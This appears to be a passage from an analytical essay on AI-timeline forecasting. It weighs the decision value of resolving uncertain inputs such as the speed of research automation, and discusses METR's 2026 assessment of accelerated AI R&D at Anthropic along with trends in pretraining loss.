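lowest expected cost when choosing now − expected cost when choosing after learning the input

If a study has probability *p* of giving the answer and otherwise reveals nothing, it is worth *p* times the value of knowing the answer, minus the cost of the study.

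In an invented example set in January 2026, a government wants outside inspection of AI laboratories in place before AI can do 99% of AI research. A rushed programme would take three years and cost $30 million, while a slower one would take five years and cost $10 million. Each year that inspection is late costs $40 million.

The speed of automation, 1/*v* in METR's simpler model, is the input that most affects the arrival date. If 37.5% of research is already automated and growth is steady, the low, middle and high values of 1/*v* give waits of 3.0, 5.7 and 8.4 years.

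| Cost in $ millions | Wait of 3.0 years | Wait of 5.7 years | Wait of 8.4 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed programme | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Slower programme | 90 | 10 | 10 | 36.7 |
| Choice made after learning the speed | 30 | 10 | 10 | 16.7 |

Without more information, the government should rush, which costs $30 million. If it could learn the speed of automation first, it would rush only in the short case, and its average cost would fall to $16.7 million. Learning the speed is therefore worth $13.3 million, and a study with a 30% chance of finding it is worth $4 million.

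In the same model, with software progress held fixed, a hardware doubling time of two years instead of three shortens the middle wait from about 5.8 years to 5.5. The rushed programme has the lower expected cost at either doubling time, by $6 million or $7 million. Settling the hardware dispute is therefore worth nothing to this government, because it can't change the choice.

The value of research into an arrival date depends on the decision as much as on the model, and it can be low even when the date is very uncertain. If the rushed programme cost only $11 million, for example, learning the speed of automation would be worth about $700,000, because rushing would be cheap insurance in every case.

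A difference that would barely change any forecast, such as the one between 1.97 and 2, can still matter when it falls at the edge of a rule. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company meets if it observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the factor was not yet 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

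### When the date is the wrong yardstick

When forecasters have little time, there is a strong case for setting aside disputes over inputs that barely change the date. Early readers of Bio Anchors could have used the date formula to do a simple calculation showing that a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would move the date by many years, without first resolving horizon length.

But inputs that barely change the arrival date can matter for other outputs. The parallelisation penalty ranks third for takeoff speed, and the elasticity between research labour and compute may determine whether a software explosion is possible. A government preparing for unemployment or a sudden concentration of power might care more about the two years after full automation than about the date it arrives.

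Policy can also depend on an input that drops out of the date. Labour's share of research inputs hardly moves the METR forecast. Yet in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the division between labour and compute bears directly on what to regulate. Tadepalli uses a model, taken from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

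To double the pace of progress by itself, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5. But a company with researchers that much more productive would want more computing power for their experiments, and if it doubled that too, labour would only need to double. After allowing for this, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%, and that limits on R&D compute therefore look more attractive.

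The argument rests on a company's incentive to buy more compute, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it bought. Compute that a company adds because AI made its researchers faster is also arguably an effect of AI. For a regulator, though, how to classify that compute matters less than whether restricting it would slow the progress.

### Whether the ranges were wide enough

Every figure in the comparison table depends on the range tested. Two analyses METR published in November 2026 are relevant to whether the ranges for algorithmic progress were wide enough.

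METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis methods give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

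METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster software would have to improve to explain it. If software supplies a share *s* of the growth in effective compute and hardware keeps its old pace, doubling the overall growth rate requires software to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast as before. That is 3 times if the share is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

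She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. She therefore puts the current uplift to labour at perhaps 10-fold, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

Bio Anchors used a single value for algorithmic progress, about 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and included no feedback from AI. Davidson's 2023 model used a range of 0.8 to 5 for the returns to software research. If research inputs grow 25% a year, that range implies that software would improve by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 OOMs a year before any help from AI. The threefold yearly gain of recent years, 0.48 OOMs, is just inside the top of that range, and two to three times as many OOMs a year would be far above it.

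However, the FTM adds AI's help separately, so its equations can produce such rates. At Davidson's best guess for ρ, AI must do at least 37% of research tasks to boost research labour 4-fold, and at least 52% to boost it 9-fold. If automation gives only its minimum boost, those figures rise to 75% and 89%. Davidson put a 10% chance on full automation by 2030, so some of his runs, those with the earliest automation, presumably reached those levels by 2026 or soon after.

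Forecasters with much more recent data also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, and thinks people who were should conclude that their earlier estimates were wrong.

The Anthropic data may also reflect a single doubling in the rate of improvement, from the same technique that produced one earlier at OpenAI. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's scores show no such break until late 2025. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, on three of the four measures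 it examined.

This fits the public data well and would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR saw far more than the public has, including the evidence behind its 80% figure, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The explanations also lead to different forecasts, because a new training technique could raise the growth rate once and leave it there, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep raising it.

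### A faster fall in pretraining loss

METR's other analysis uses the pretraining loss that OpenAI published for 13 base models, measured on code kept out of their training. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

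Under the usual scaling laws, each additional order of magnitude of effective compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore implies that effective compute for pretraining grew at least seven times as fast as before, on a logarithmic scale. If that is the new trend, no range from 2020 or 2023 covers such a large change in the total growth rate.

The ratio depends heavily on the slow years, though. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Since 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year, only about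 twice the earlier rate. On that reading, the rate doubled but the gains arrived late, and the data are little help in predicting how fast pretraining will improve next year. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

Models with similar pretraining loss can also differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect it. The break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in the ECI. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according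 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The size of this gap matters because OpenAI has proposed that companies pace themselves partly by agreeing on limits to loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that the capability of open-weight models at a given loss has risen 52% as fast as the capability of the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov isn't sure this holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

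The November evidence shows that the upper ends of the old ranges for algorithmic progress were too low, but it doesn't make the other disputed inputs important. If total growth has doubled from 1.19 to about 2.4 OOMs a year, assuming that FLOP/$ doubles every three years instead of every two delays the estimated arrival of a milestone 10 OOMs away by about a month.

Ranges can also be too narrow in the other direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. In the AI 2027 code, such a correction to the starting horizon would have seemed to barely change the arrival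 date.

### Disputes that research could settle

The speed of automation meets all three parts of the rule because it moves the METR forecast by five or six years, several decisions depend on it, and there are practical ways to study it. METR's note on the simpler model suggests repeating studies of how much AI speeds up researchers, trying older models on the tasks people now give to newer ones, and counting how many tasks AI takes over each year. None of these requires a new theory of intelligence, and the first results would arrive within months.

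The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is another good dispute to settle, because the competing explanations imply different future growth. If reasoning training caused a single doubling, the growth rate should stay near its present level. If AI is increasingly responsible, the rate should keep rising even if R&D compute doesn't grow faster. Anthropic already has records of that compute, which would also test Tadepalli's account.

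The parallelisation penalty, λ, is starting to matter, and the same cause may make it easier to estimate. Separating λ from r requires an abrupt change in research effort, such as a tenfold rise in effective labour. Researchers would need to know how much of the rise came from faster work and how much from more parallel work, since only parallel work adds to duplication. A study would hardly be worthwhile for predicting the arrival date alone, but it could be for predicting takeoff speed.

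One dispute about what happens after full automation might take little effort to settle. Some algorithms help more as training runs get larger, so progress measured while compute was growing may overstate what AI researchers could achieve with fixed hardware. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the size of the overstatement depends on how companies measure progress. He expects it to be small if they compare new and old algorithms every few months, at nearly the same scale. He is guessing about their methods, and asks the companies to publish the data.
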